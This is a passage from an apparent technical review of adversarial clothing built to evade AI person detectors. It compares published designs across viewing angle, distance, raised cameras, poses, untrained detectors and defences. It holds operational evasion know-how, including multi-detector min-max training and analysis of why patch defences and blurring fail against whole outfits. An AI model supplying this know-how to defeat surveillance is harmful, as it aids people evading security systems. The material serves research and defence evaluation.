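The comparison between simulated and filmed shirts should probably cover distributions as well as distances. Useful quantities would be the share of the print hidden in folds, how far the print slips around the body, and how strongly the visible parts are compressed. If folds hid between 5% and 25% of the print on filmed shirts but between 2% and 10% on simulated ones, the simulated fabric would be too smooth, even if the average error in centimetres was small. The hidden share would also be simple to measure, by counting how many of the printed marks on the side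 facing the camera are missing from view.

### Why a higher success rate does not measure the fit

Without such measurements, papers cite a higher attack success rate on camera as evidence that the warp used in training is realistic. This evidence is indirect because the success rate measures how well the finished print works, which depends on many things besides the cloth model.

The starting image can affect success rates far more than the cloth model does. Most of the cloaks in *3D Invisible Cloak* began as a picture of an orange teddy bear, and the weakest of these succeeded in 87% of photographs at three metres. In the same setting, cloaks that began as green leaves succeeded in 28%, and those that began as red apples in 52%. Adding the wrinkle overlay to the teddy bear raised the success rate by 7 points. Judging a cloth model's realism by success rates would require ruling out much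 larger effects, such as that of the starting image, that are unrelated to cloth.

The ablations compare prints that differ only in the warp, which removes most of this problem, but their results still lead to odd conclusions if treated as a measure of realism. AdvCaT gained 67 points from random deformations, and the 2020 T-shirt gained 20 from deformations taken from film, so the random ones would count as more than three times as realistic.

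A more accurate cloth model could even lower the success rate. Real folds hide parts of the print and make the optimization harder, and Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts suggest that a hard enough warp results in a weaker pattern. A model that left out the deepest folds might then produce a stronger print, because less of the optimization would go to frames where the print could not evade the detector.

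The detector's threshold also hides errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a print scores 0.1 on simulated cloth. If the real folds raise the score to 0.4, the frame still counts as a success, although the simulation badly underestimated the effect of the folds. On another frame, a tiny error that moves the score from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a success into a failure. Publishing the scores for the same pose on simulated and filmed cloth would help, but lighting and printing would still affect them. The cloth model can be tested alone only by comparing the positions of marks on the simulated and real fabric.

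## How much evasion is lost when the wearer turns, moves or walks away

Most success rates for adversarial clothing are averages over a slow turn, a short walk or a range of poses. An average of 80% can mean that the detector misses the wearer 80% of the time from every side, or that it always misses them from the front and back but easily detects them from the side. A real camera sees a person walking past from both good and bad angles, so the success rate at each angle matters as much as the average.

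### A print on a turning cylinder

Some of the loss is plain geometry. As a rough model, a torso is an upright cylinder with a radius of 16 cm, or about 100 cm round, and the print on its front is 32 cm wide. The print then spans 2 radians, about 115 degrees. Seen from far away, a point at angle $\alpha$ from the camera's direction appears $16\sin\alpha$ cm from the middle of the body, and it passes out of sight when $\alpha$ exceeds 90 degrees. After a turn of $\theta$ radians, up to a quarter turn, the apparent width of the print in centimetres is

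$$W(\theta) = 16\left[\sin\!\big(\min(\theta+1,\ \tfrac{\pi}{2})\big) - \sin(\theta-1)\right]$$

The table also divides the print into four vertical strips, each 8 cm wide on the cloth. Strip A is on the side that turns towards the camera and strip D is on the side that turns away.

| Turn | Whole print | Strip A | Strip B | Strip C | Strip D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 26.9 cm | 5.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
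| 30° | 23.3 cm | 7.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 60° | 15.2 cm | 7.6 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 90° | 7.4 cm | 5.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

At 30 degrees the print looks only 13% narrower, and all of it stays in view until about 33 degrees, when the far edge disappears. The exact shape of the chest hardly matters at 30 degrees, because a flat print would also look 13% narrower.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that their 2020 T-shirt, when filmed, worked well up to 20 degrees and much less well at 30. They attribute the sharp drop to occlusion of the pattern. In the cylinder model, none of the print is hidden at 30 degrees, and an arm hanging straight down would stay beside it throughout the turn. The print's reduced apparent width can't explain the drop alone, but an arm that swings forward or bends across the chest would cover some of the print.

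Uneven compression is a more likely cause. Strip D shrinks by 60% while strip A grows by a third, so the pattern's shapes no longer have the proportions that the optimizer tested. The training warps probably included few such views, because they came from frames in which software could find the corners of a checkerboard. Those corners are hard to find in a strip seen almost edge-on. The drop would also look sudden if many frames had scored just below the confidence threshold.

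### Garments with a print all round

AdvTexture covers the whole garment, so some of the pattern stays in view as the wearer turns. When Hu and colleagues filmed a T-shirt made with it, the attack success rate, averaged over nine confidence thresholds, was close to 1.0 from directly in front and behind. It was lower near 90 and 270 degrees, where the camera sees less of the cloth. They also filmed tiled versions of the 2019 board patch and the 2020 T-shirt pattern, whose success rates stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle.

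The AdvTexture shirt's success rate averaged 0.743 overall. Even if it had succeeded in every frame within 45 degrees of the front or back, it would still have averaged about 0.49 in the other half of the frames, which show the wearer from the side. The shirt therefore loses at most about half its effect from the side, whereas a chest print stops working there.

Hu and colleagues report that AdvCaT, the 2023 camouflage outfit, evades detection strongly from all around the body. But when Wang and colleagues filmed it beside AdvTiles, AdvCaT's success rate varied widely with the angle, while that of AdvTiles stayed high. Their AdvCaT clothes may have been made less accurately than the originals, and a different person wore them.

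*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tests clothes against systems that combine an ordinary and a thermal camera. It includes one of the most detailed breakdowns by angle, with a measurement every 18 degrees, and reports successful evasion all the way round. It reports that earlier methods work only within about 30 degrees of the front, and attributes its wider coverage to training on a 3D model.

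### What random camouflage does from the side

Detectors also miss some people in ordinary clothes, so a breakdown by angle needs a control at every angle. Wang and colleagues included one, an unoptimized camouflage pattern, in their rendered tests against YOLOv5. These are the success rates at six angles. The AdvTexture figures are for a single patch, not the tiled outfit that did much better in the same paper.

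| Print | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 24.0% | 14.1% | 49.3% | 29.5% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| AdvTexture, one patch | 48.9% | 39.1% | 45.6% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 46.0% |
| AdvCaT | 49.0% | 19.6% | 77.0% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| AdvTiles | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

When the figure in random camouflage was seen from the side, at 90 degrees, the detector missed it almost half the time. This control did slightly better than the AdvTexture patch at both side views, although the patch seems equally good from every angle when viewed on its own. AdvCaT's best result was 77.0% at 90 degrees, but random camouflage achieved nearly two thirds of that.

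The control also raises doubts about the test. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on camera at any angle, so the 49.3% probably reflects something about the rendered images, such as a narrow side-on figure pasted onto a dark or rainy street. Random camouflage evaded detection only 12.8% of the time in Wang and colleagues' main digital test, so the conditions in the breakdown must have been harder for the detector. The researchers don't explain why.

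AdvTiles is less affected by this problem because it scored above 95% at every angle, far above any control.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) compared clothes designed to evade YOLOv9 on a thermal camera with two controls, ordinary clothing and a random pattern. Indoors, the detector missed people 7.12% of the time in ordinary clothing, 26.53% in the random pattern and 80.11% in the adversarial pattern. About 19 of the 73 percentage points between ordinary and adversarial clothing therefore came from wearing any such pattern, and the optimization added the other 54. The outdoor figures were similar, at 8.38%, 23.03% and 76.85%.

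### Walking away from the camera

A print works only if it covers enough pixels in the image. Suppose a person 170 cm tall is 300 pixels tall in the image at 3 metres. A 2 cm patch of colour is then about 3.5 pixels wide. At 7 metres the patch is 1.5 pixels wide, and at 9 metres it is barely more than one. Neighbouring colours start to blend, while the person's outline stays much clearer than the pattern.

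The filmed garments all weaken within a few metres:

- Xu and colleagues' T-shirt worked well out to 4 metres. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly.
- AdvTexture's average ASR fell from 0.791 at 1.6 metres to 0.257 at 7 metres. Hu and colleagues measured seven distances, with 192 frames at each.
- AdvCaT stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres.
- The thermal clothing lost its effect quickly beyond 8 metres.

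These distances depend on the camera and detector as well as the cloth. With a longer lens or a detector that accepts larger images, the same pattern would appear in more detail. A wearer can also be too close, which is why Hu and colleagues shrank their video frames for the YOLOv3 shirt. Each print works best within a range of apparent sizes, which distance only roughly indicates.

Wang and colleagues' rendered test again includes random camouflage, which evaded detection more often as the figure got smaller. One can allow for this by asking what share of the figures that the detector would have found in random camouflage the print manages to hide. If $A$ is the print's success rate and $C$ is the control's, that share is

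$$\frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

This assumes that the print also hides every figure that random camouflage hides.

| | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage, success rate | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| AdvTiles, success rate | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| AdvTiles, adjusted | 95% | 93% | 90% | 60% | 42% |
| AdvCaT, success rate | 65.2% | 40.8% | 42.0% | 33.5% | 29.1% |
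| AdvCaT, adjusted | 58% | 22% | 17% | 5% | below 0 |
| Board patch, success rate | 1.4% | 6.3% | 13.9% | 21.7% | 28.1% |

AdvTiles' raw success rate falls by about a third between 3 and 9 metres, which understates its decline. The adjusted rate falls by more than half, and nearly all of that drop occurs beyond 6 metres. AdvCaT has little effect by 7.5 metres and does worse than random camouflage at 9 metres.

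The 2019 board patch does no better than random camouflage, the control, at any distance. Its measured evasion rises 20-fold as the wearer walks away, but probably only because small figures are harder to detect.

Distance tests that use a turning wearer also mix the effects of distance and angle, because a print may lose its effect at a shorter distance from the side than from the front. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* separates the two by testing a wearer who directly faces the camera or faces away from it, in addition to averaging over all angles at each distance. The visible-thermal clothing has the longest reported range, evading detection at distances sampled every 2.5 metres from 2.5 to 20 metres.

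### Raised cameras

Many surveillance cameras look down at people, which foreshortens the chest and makes the head and shoulders more prominent. The actors wearing AdvCaT faced a camera at roughly shoulder height. In Wang and colleagues' rendered test, AdvCaT's success rate was 47.0% with the camera 5 degrees above horizontal, 20.5% at 15 degrees and 15.1% at 30. Random camouflage scored 24.3%, 22.7% and 16.4%, so AdvCaT had lost its advantage by 15 degrees. AdvTiles' success rate fell only from 98.8% to 88.9% over the same range.

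Zhou and colleagues tested much steeper views by running the detector YOLOv3 on rendered clips of a walking figure. The test lacks clips of ordinary clothes, but a rival print, FnFAttack, can serve as a rough substitute because it was the weakest print in the comparison. FnFAttack is a 2023 pattern designed to fool software that tracks objects through a video, and it had been optimized on another detector.

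| Print | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' outfit | 87.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| AdvTexture | 67.1% | 80.6% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| AdvCaT | 21.0% | 40.3% | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| FnFAttack | 7.3% | 22.6% | 31.8% | 52.5% |

Zhou and colleagues write that AdvCaT fails almost entirely under all the raised cameras, which is hard to reconcile with its 58.2% success rate at 70 degrees. FnFAttack's 52.5% at the same angle suggests that the detector may miss many walkers there whatever they wear, in which case AdvCaT adds only a few percentage points. At 40 degrees, where FnFAttack rarely succeeds, AdvCaT succeeds 21.0% of the time, while AdvTexture and the newer outfit still have large effects of their own.

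The 40-degree column is therefore the most informative, and Zhou and colleagues' outfit does worst there. They trained and tested the outfit only between 40 and 70 degrees, so we can't tell from these figures how it would do at eye level. A camera in a long corridor would see an approaching person from low angles first.

### Crouching, sitting and running

Xu and colleagues filmed three postures separately, with the camera pointing straight at the wearer from one or two metres away. The second column is for the print trained without bending.

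| Posture | TPS print | Affine-only print |
|---|---|---|
| Running in place | 63% | 52% |
| Crouching | 53% | 27% |
| Sitting | 32% | 26% |

Running in place did not obviously reduce evasion. The 63% success rate was slightly above the T-shirt's overall 57%, probably because the runner stayed close to the camera and kept facing it. Sitting was the hardest posture, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how much of the print it hides. They also had a wearer cover part of the shirt with a hand, and both prints could fail when the hand covered a large area.

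The comparison between the prints fits that explanation, because making a print tolerate bending doesn't help with the parts the camera can't see. Training on bent cloth nearly doubled the success rate for crouching, which squashes the shirt but leaves much of it in view. It added only 6 points for sitting.

An outfit with printed sleeves and trousers has more pattern left when part of it is hidden or distorted, but walking can still make the outfit less effective, as it did in the roadside tests of AdvSerial. Each stride both covers and compresses parts of the print, and reporting results by phase of the stride would help separate the two effects.

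Training on varied poses reduces the loss of evasion but doesn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues measured an average of 38% for DAP, the patch trained with simulated creases, on the same five recorded motion sequences where UV-Attack averaged 79%.

### Older garments in newer tests

AdvCaT has had more re-tests than most garments, and its success rate ranges from 25% to 97%.

| Test | Detector | Wearer and camera | Success rate |
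|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, filmed | Faster R-CNN | Upright, turning slowly, camera at 1.55 m | 85.94% |
| Li and colleagues, rendered | R-CNN | One fixed pose | 97.20% |
| Li and colleagues, rendered | R-CNN | Many poses | 25.50% |
| Li and colleagues, filmed | R-CNN | Moving freely | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, rendered | YOLOv5 | Upright | 73.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, rendered | YOLOv3 | Walking, camera 40–70° above horizontal | 40.8% |

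The 25.50% figure uses an IoU threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5 it rises to 28.5%, which Li and colleagues report in their abstract, so the threshold makes little difference here.

It would be a mistake to subtract 25% from 85.94% and call the result the cost of movement. The wearers, clothes, cameras and places all changed as well. Li and colleagues' two rendered tests are much closer to a controlled comparison, since the detector and thresholds stayed the same while the poses changed. They ran the same pair of tests on other prints:

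| Print | R-CNN, fixed pose | R-CNN, many poses | YOLOv3, fixed pose | YOLOv3, many poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 T-shirt pattern, tiled | 61.04% | 11.30% | 75.00% | 10.30% |
| AdvTexture | 22.54% | 6.75% | 45.89% | 8.40% |
| AdvCaT | 97.20% | 25.50% | 93.18% | 23.40% |
| UV-Attack | 98.36% | 85.80% | 97.21% | 88.40% |

UV-Attack has two columns of results for each detector, one for a version of the print trained in a fixed pose and one for a version trained on many poses. The three older prints lost 70% to 86% of their success rate when the poses varied. Other designs therefore share the weakness of fixed-pose training seen in UV-Attack's ablation.

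The AdvTexture row is weaker evidence about movement than it seems, because the print scored only 22.54% and 45.89% on a motionless figure, far below what other groups have measured. Li and colleagues could not test the rival prints directly on their posable figures, so they rebuilt them from the published methods, which may have weakened AdvTexture. Zhou and colleagues used the rivals' official code and original settings, and in their walking clips AdvTexture scored 80.7%, twice as much as AdvCaT.

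AdvTexture probably did better in those clips because its design doesn't depend on where each part of the print falls on the body, so a steep view disrupts it less than a print fitted to a figure seen from near eye level. The choice of detector may also have contributed, since Zhou and colleagues used YOLOv3, while AdvCaT's advantage in the original work was clearest against Faster R-CNN.

Both re-tests came from teams promoting a new garment, and both used conditions that suited it. Li and colleagues drew the test poses from the distribution they had used to train UV-Attack. Zhou and colleagues placed the test cameras within the range of heights they had used to train their own outfit. AdvCaT had not been trained for those poses or camera heights. Its low scores aren't wrong, since real wearers move and real cameras hang from ceilings, but the tests compare training conditions as much as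 methods. Retraining AdvCaT with many poses or raised cameras would show how much of the gap its method could close.

### One good frame

Even a success rate measured under realistic conditions can mislead if it counts frames separately. Zhou and colleagues' filmed outfit evaded detection in 86.2% of frames. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of getting through a clip of 100 frames without a detection would be

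$$0.862^{100} \approx 0.0000004$$

or about one clip in three million. Their clips were longer still, with about 180 frames each, yet 39.6% of them contained no detection at all.

The frames are not independent, because two frames a sixtieth of a second apart show nearly the same folds from nearly the same angle, and the detector tends to succeed or fail on both. Detections cluster in certain clips and moments. Raising 0.862 to the power of 6.2 gives 0.396, so for this purpose a three-second clip was equivalent to only about six independent frames.

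The rendered clips show the same clustering. AdvCaT evaded detection in 40.8% of frames on average, with a spread of 33.4 points. If that spread is a standard deviation between clips, it is ten times what we would expect if frames were independent. AdvCaT must have hidden the walker most of the time with some combinations of camera position and background, and hardly at all with others. Only 4.2% of AdvCaT's clips had no detections, compared with 36.8% of AdvTexture's. In a longer clip that Zhou and colleagues plotted frame by frame, the detector's confidence score for the AdvTexture wearer repeatedly swung between low and high.

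Clustering of detections helps the wearer in any one short clip, but less over a whole visit. The clips covered 12 directions around the body, with four clips from each. Someone who crosses a room and turns a corner is seen from several of those directions, and the detector is likely to find them from at least one. Zhou and colleagues do not report which directions produced the detections, so it is unclear whether a careful wearer could avoid those directions.

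If a single detection triggers the alarm, a second camera makes escape much harder. If two cameras watched from different sides and their results were independent, the wearer would escape both in 16% of three-second clips. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on whether the same movements expose the wearer to both cameras.

A wearer can also be detected before coming close enough for the print to work. Suppose a detector can find ordinary pedestrians 20 metres away and a print works only within 6 metres. A person approaching at one metre per second, the walking speed in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, would be exposed for 14 seconds before the print began to help. At 25 frames per second, the camera would record 350 frames in that time, and detecting the person in any one of them would be enough.

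## Detectors the clothing was not trained against, and defences

Most headline success rates come from tests on the detector that the designers optimized the pattern against, with full access to its weights. Someone walking past an unknown camera has no such access, so the clothing helps only if its pattern also works against whatever detector that camera uses.

### Scores against unfamiliar detectors

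The early prints worked poorly against detectors they were not trained on. In digital tests, Xu and colleagues hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 61%, using a T-shirt pattern optimized for each. When they tested each pattern on the other detector, the rates fell to between 10% and 13%. A print optimized without modelling how cloth bends and the 2019 board patch did equally badly in this test. Modelling the bending therefore added about 26 percentage points on the detector used in training and almost nothing on the other.

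Later outfits transferred better to other detectors, especially those related to the one they were optimized against. The table compares AdvCaT and UV-Attack, both optimized against Faster R-CNN or its predecessor and tested on rendered figures in a fixed pose. The middle column comes from the UV-Attack team's re-test of AdvCaT.

| Tested on | AdvCaT, original test | AdvCaT, re-test | UV-Attack |
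|---|---|---|---|
| Detector used in training | 99.36% | 97.20% | 98.36% |
| Mask R-CNN | 92.22% | 92.20% | 93.50% |
| Deformable DETR | 65.11% | 67.50% | 68.18% |
| RetinaNet | – | 45.65% | 75.95% |
| FCOS | – | 35.20% | 64.50% |
| YOLOv3 | 28.21% | 28.50% | 50.45% |
| YOLOv8 | – | 25.25% | 49.50% |
| SSD | – | 20.24% | 38.50% |

The main text of the AdvCaT paper gives 23.26% for YOLOv3, but the supplement lists that figure for a pattern trained on Deformable DETR. The 28.21% in the supplement also agrees better with the re-test.

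Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, so the 92% is weak evidence of how the clothing would perform against an unknown detector. Patterns can also transfer poorly between versions of the same detector. An AdvCaT pattern trained on YOLOv3 succeeded only 20% of the time against YOLOv2.

Wang and colleagues tested AdvTiles on newer detectors. In digital tests, a pattern trained on YOLOv8 scored 75.8% on YOLOv5, 63.2% on YOLO26 and 97.2% on FCOS. YOLO26 works without non-maximum suppression, so dropping that step does not protect a detector. These results may be better than average, since Wang and colleagues chose them as examples from a comparison of ten detectors. FCOS also seems to have trouble with busy clothes in general. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, FCOS had an average precision (AP) of 64 on rendered figures in random patterns, compared with 89 for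 Faster R-CNN.

There are fewer results from real clothes. UV-Attack's printed outfit evaded Mask R-CNN in 78% of frames and Deformable DETR in 65%, compared with 82% for the detector used in training. Zhou and colleagues' filmed outfit scored between 62.8% and 86.2% on five detectors, with the highest score on YOLOv3. Some of the misses on the other four may be due to the steep camera angle.

### Training against several detectors

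A designer who doesn't know which detector to expect can train against several. The obvious method is to average their losses, but the optimizer may then make most of its progress on the easiest detector and neglect the others. Xu and colleagues used min-max training, which shifts the weight towards whichever detector still finds the wearer best:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(\delta)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_i-\frac{1}{N}\Big)^2+\lambda\,g(\delta)$$

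Here $\phi_i$ is the average loss on detector $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The inner step sets the weights to maximize the total, and the outer step changes the pattern $\delta$ to minimize it. The term with $\gamma$ penalizes unequal weights, and $g$ is the usual roughness penalty.

With two detectors and losses of 0.8 and 0.4, setting $\gamma = 1$ gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the harder detector gets all the weight, and at $\gamma = 10$ the weights are almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.48.

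These are the digital success rates for the 2020 T-shirt pattern:

| Training | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| On the tested detector alone | 61% | 74% |
| On the other detector alone | 10% | 13% |
| On both, averaged | 32% | 60% |
| On both, min-max | 47% | 53% |

Min-max training did 15 points better than averaging on Faster R-CNN and 7 points worse on YOLOv2. A single shirt for both detectors still did worse than a shirt made for each, by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 21 on YOLOv2. Training used both detectors, so the last two rows don't show how well the shirt would evade a third.

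UV-Attack first trained its pattern on two detectors from the start, but the loss fell slowly. It instead trained on one detector for 300 rounds and then on both for another 20, which made the pattern more effective against five of six detectors not used in training.

### Whether transfer has improved

Some of the apparent progress since 2020 comes from the choice of detectors. Xu and colleagues tested transfer between two very different designs, while later papers include close relatives of the detector used in training, such as Mask R-CNN. Confidence thresholds don't explain the progress, because Xu and colleagues used 0.7, which makes evasion easier than the 0.5 used for AdvCaT and UV-Attack.

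Covering more of the body does not by itself make a pattern work well against other detectors. UV-Attack repeated the earlier T-shirt pattern over a whole figure, and its success rate was 61% against the detector used in training but only 17% against YOLOv3 and 15% against YOLOv8.

Transfer to detectors the clothing was not trained against has probably improved. The best evidence is a comparison of AdvCaT and UV-Attack using the same pose and thresholds, in which UV-Attack did 18 to 30 points better on RetinaNet, FCOS, SSD and both versions of YOLO. The re-test closely reproduced AdvCaT's original scores, so a poor copy of AdvCaT can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may exist because AdvCaT is limited to a few camouflage colours to make it look ordinary. UV-Attack still loses about half its effect on YOLOv8, even with a motionless figure.

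### Why patch defences struggle with a whole outfit

Many defences search the image for a patch, then mask it or paint over it before running the detector. This works when the patch is small, because the person's head, legs and outline remain. An adversarial outfit covers so much of the body that removing all the suspicious cloth removes most of the person. A defence that searches for a compact square may also fail to identify the outfit as a patch.

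*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* first measured the effect of size with FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong responses inside the detector rather than searching for patches. Against a patch of the usual size, Faster R-CNN's AP was 37 without FNC and at least 53 with it. The researchers then made the patch one and a half times as wide and tall. For a person whose box is 100 by 300 pixels, this raises the patch's share of the box from about 13% to 30%. Against a patch of this size optimized against FNC, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one.

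They then printed clothes and filmed two people turning in a circle. One outfit used a pattern optimized against ordinary Faster R-CNN. The other used a pattern optimized jointly against the ordinary detector, a version with FNC and a version with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version had learned from images with tiny, deliberate changes to individual pixels rather than patterned clothes. The table gives both outfits' success rates against six of the nine defences.

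| Defence | What it does | Outfit made against the ordinary detector | Outfit made against three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on altered images | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | Filters complex regions | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| LGS | Weakens sharp changes in brightness | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| SAC | Outlines patches and removes them | 96.09% | 96.09% |
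| NAPGuard | Uses a second detector to find patches | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | Limits strong internal responses | 95.31% | 98.44% |

SAC and NAPGuard did not change how well either outfit evaded detection, so they probably never identified the clothes as adversarial patches. SAC can also remove too much of an image. It lowered the detector's AP from 89 to 48 on rendered figures wearing harmless random patterns.

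Adversarial training was never intended to counter clothes, but it nearly eliminated the effect of those designed without taking it into account. The jointly trained outfit still succeeded at least 64.84% of the time against each of the nine defences, including seven not used in its training. The defences generally worked best when the wearer stood side-on. When the wearer faced the camera, the outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

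### Blurring high-contrast patterns

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence against whole textures as well as patches. The defence finds strong contrast at several scales and blurs it. Blurring a shirt removes the pattern's detail but can leave a person-shaped object for the detector to find.

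The software converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If the top row of a block has brightness values $a$ and $b$ and the bottom row has $c$ and $d$, the contrast is

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(b+d-a-c)^2 + (c+d-a-b)^2 + (a+d-b-c)^2}$$

The three brackets measure differences from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonals. A block with 0.8 and 0.4 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.8 in the bottom row has a contrast of 0.4. On a nearly plain shirt, a block with 0.50 and 0.52 in both rows has a contrast of 0.02. The software averages each block's contrast with those of the neighbouring blocks and flags any average above 0.17.

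To find coarser patterns, it replaces each block with a single value, $(a+b+c+d)/2$, and repeats the process on the smaller image. Each block covers 4 × 4 original pixels on the second pass and 8 × 8 on the third. This is a Haar wavelet transform. Unlike a Fourier transform of the whole image, it shows where each pattern is.

The best scale depends on distance. A large pattern close to the camera may need a coarse pass, but that pass could blur out a distant person entirely. The software therefore runs the detector on the original image and on three blurred versions, made with one, two and three passes, then merges the boxes.

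An attacker could avoid the blur by using a low-contrast pattern, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with adversarial training. They argue that any pattern too faint to flag must also change the pixels only slightly, which adversarial training covers. But they prove only the reverse, that small pixel changes produce low contrast. Changing a whole shirt from white to black alters every pixel greatly but creates no contrast within the shirt.

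Their tests are better support. They attacked the defence in three ways: by computing gradients through it, by penalizing contrast in the pattern, and by keeping the pattern's whole brightness range below the threshold. Against a board patch, AP under the strongest of these attacks was 59 with the blur alone and 88 with the combination.

The next table gives the AP in digital tests where the clothing patterns were also optimized against the defence.

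| Detector, with adversarial training | AdvTexture, no blur | AdvTexture, with blur | AdvCaT, no blur | AdvCaT, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 29.08 | 70.08 | 39.59 | 54.64 |
| FCOS | 30.07 | 66.60 | 18.33 | 31.77 |
| YOLOv8 | 57.39 | 67.29 | 51.42 | 53.07 |

The blur recovers much more against AdvTexture than against AdvCaT, probably because camouflage colours have less contrast. It adds less than two points against AdvCaT on YOLOv8, where the older LGS defence does better, at 60.42.

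Faster R-CNN lost little of its normal accuracy. Its AP on ordinary pedestrian photographs hardly changed, while its mean AP on COCO, which averages stricter and looser tests of box fit, fell from 0.374 to 0.349. The adversarially trained YOLOv8 started out much weaker, with an AP of only 66 on pedestrians in ordinary clothes. Running the detector four times also raised the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image on the graphics card used. At that speed, it can process about 18 images per second, too few to keep up with a camera recording 25 frames per second.

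Zhang and colleagues used 192 frames from existing videos of each of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, in which the wearers turned on the spot. The designers had optimized both garments against an undefended detector. Adversarial training alone gave an AP of 99 for AdvTexture and 100 for AdvCaT, which left almost no room for the blur to help. The blur alone gave 86 and 19. The physical test therefore doesn't show whether the combination would work against a printed outfit designed to defeat it, or how well it would work on someone walking.

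### Other frames and other cameras

Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next and can estimate a person's position through a short gap. A single detection may be enough to start a track, so a garment that causes scattered misses may not hide its wearer for long. But the tracker needs that first detection, and Zhou and colleagues' outfit prevented it in about 40% of short clips. Their tests don't show how long a tracker would have followed the wearer in the other 60%.

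A thermal camera records heat radiation, so a pattern made only of printed colours has little effect on it. In 2026, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* introduced clothing that combines printed fabric with aluminium film to evade detectors that use both visible and thermal images. On camera, the clothing succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 9.4% to 19.6% for ordinary clothes, depending on the detector. Against eight defences, its success rate was still at least 70%.

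How well a pattern works against a system it was not trained on depends on how that system combines the two images. A pattern trained on a detector that merges them at the start succeeded only 1% of the time in digital tests against a pair of separate detectors. Training on four kinds of system together raised the success rate to 96.2%. The resulting pattern also succeeded between 76.4% and 99.0% of the time against four systems left out of the training.

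Using separate visible-light and thermal detectors may still help the camera's owner. On camera, the clothing evaded the visible-light detector 61.2% of the time and the thermal one 64.4%. If either detector could trigger the alarm and both rates covered the same moments, the wearer would evade both between 26% and 61% of the time, depending on how correlated the detectors' misses were.
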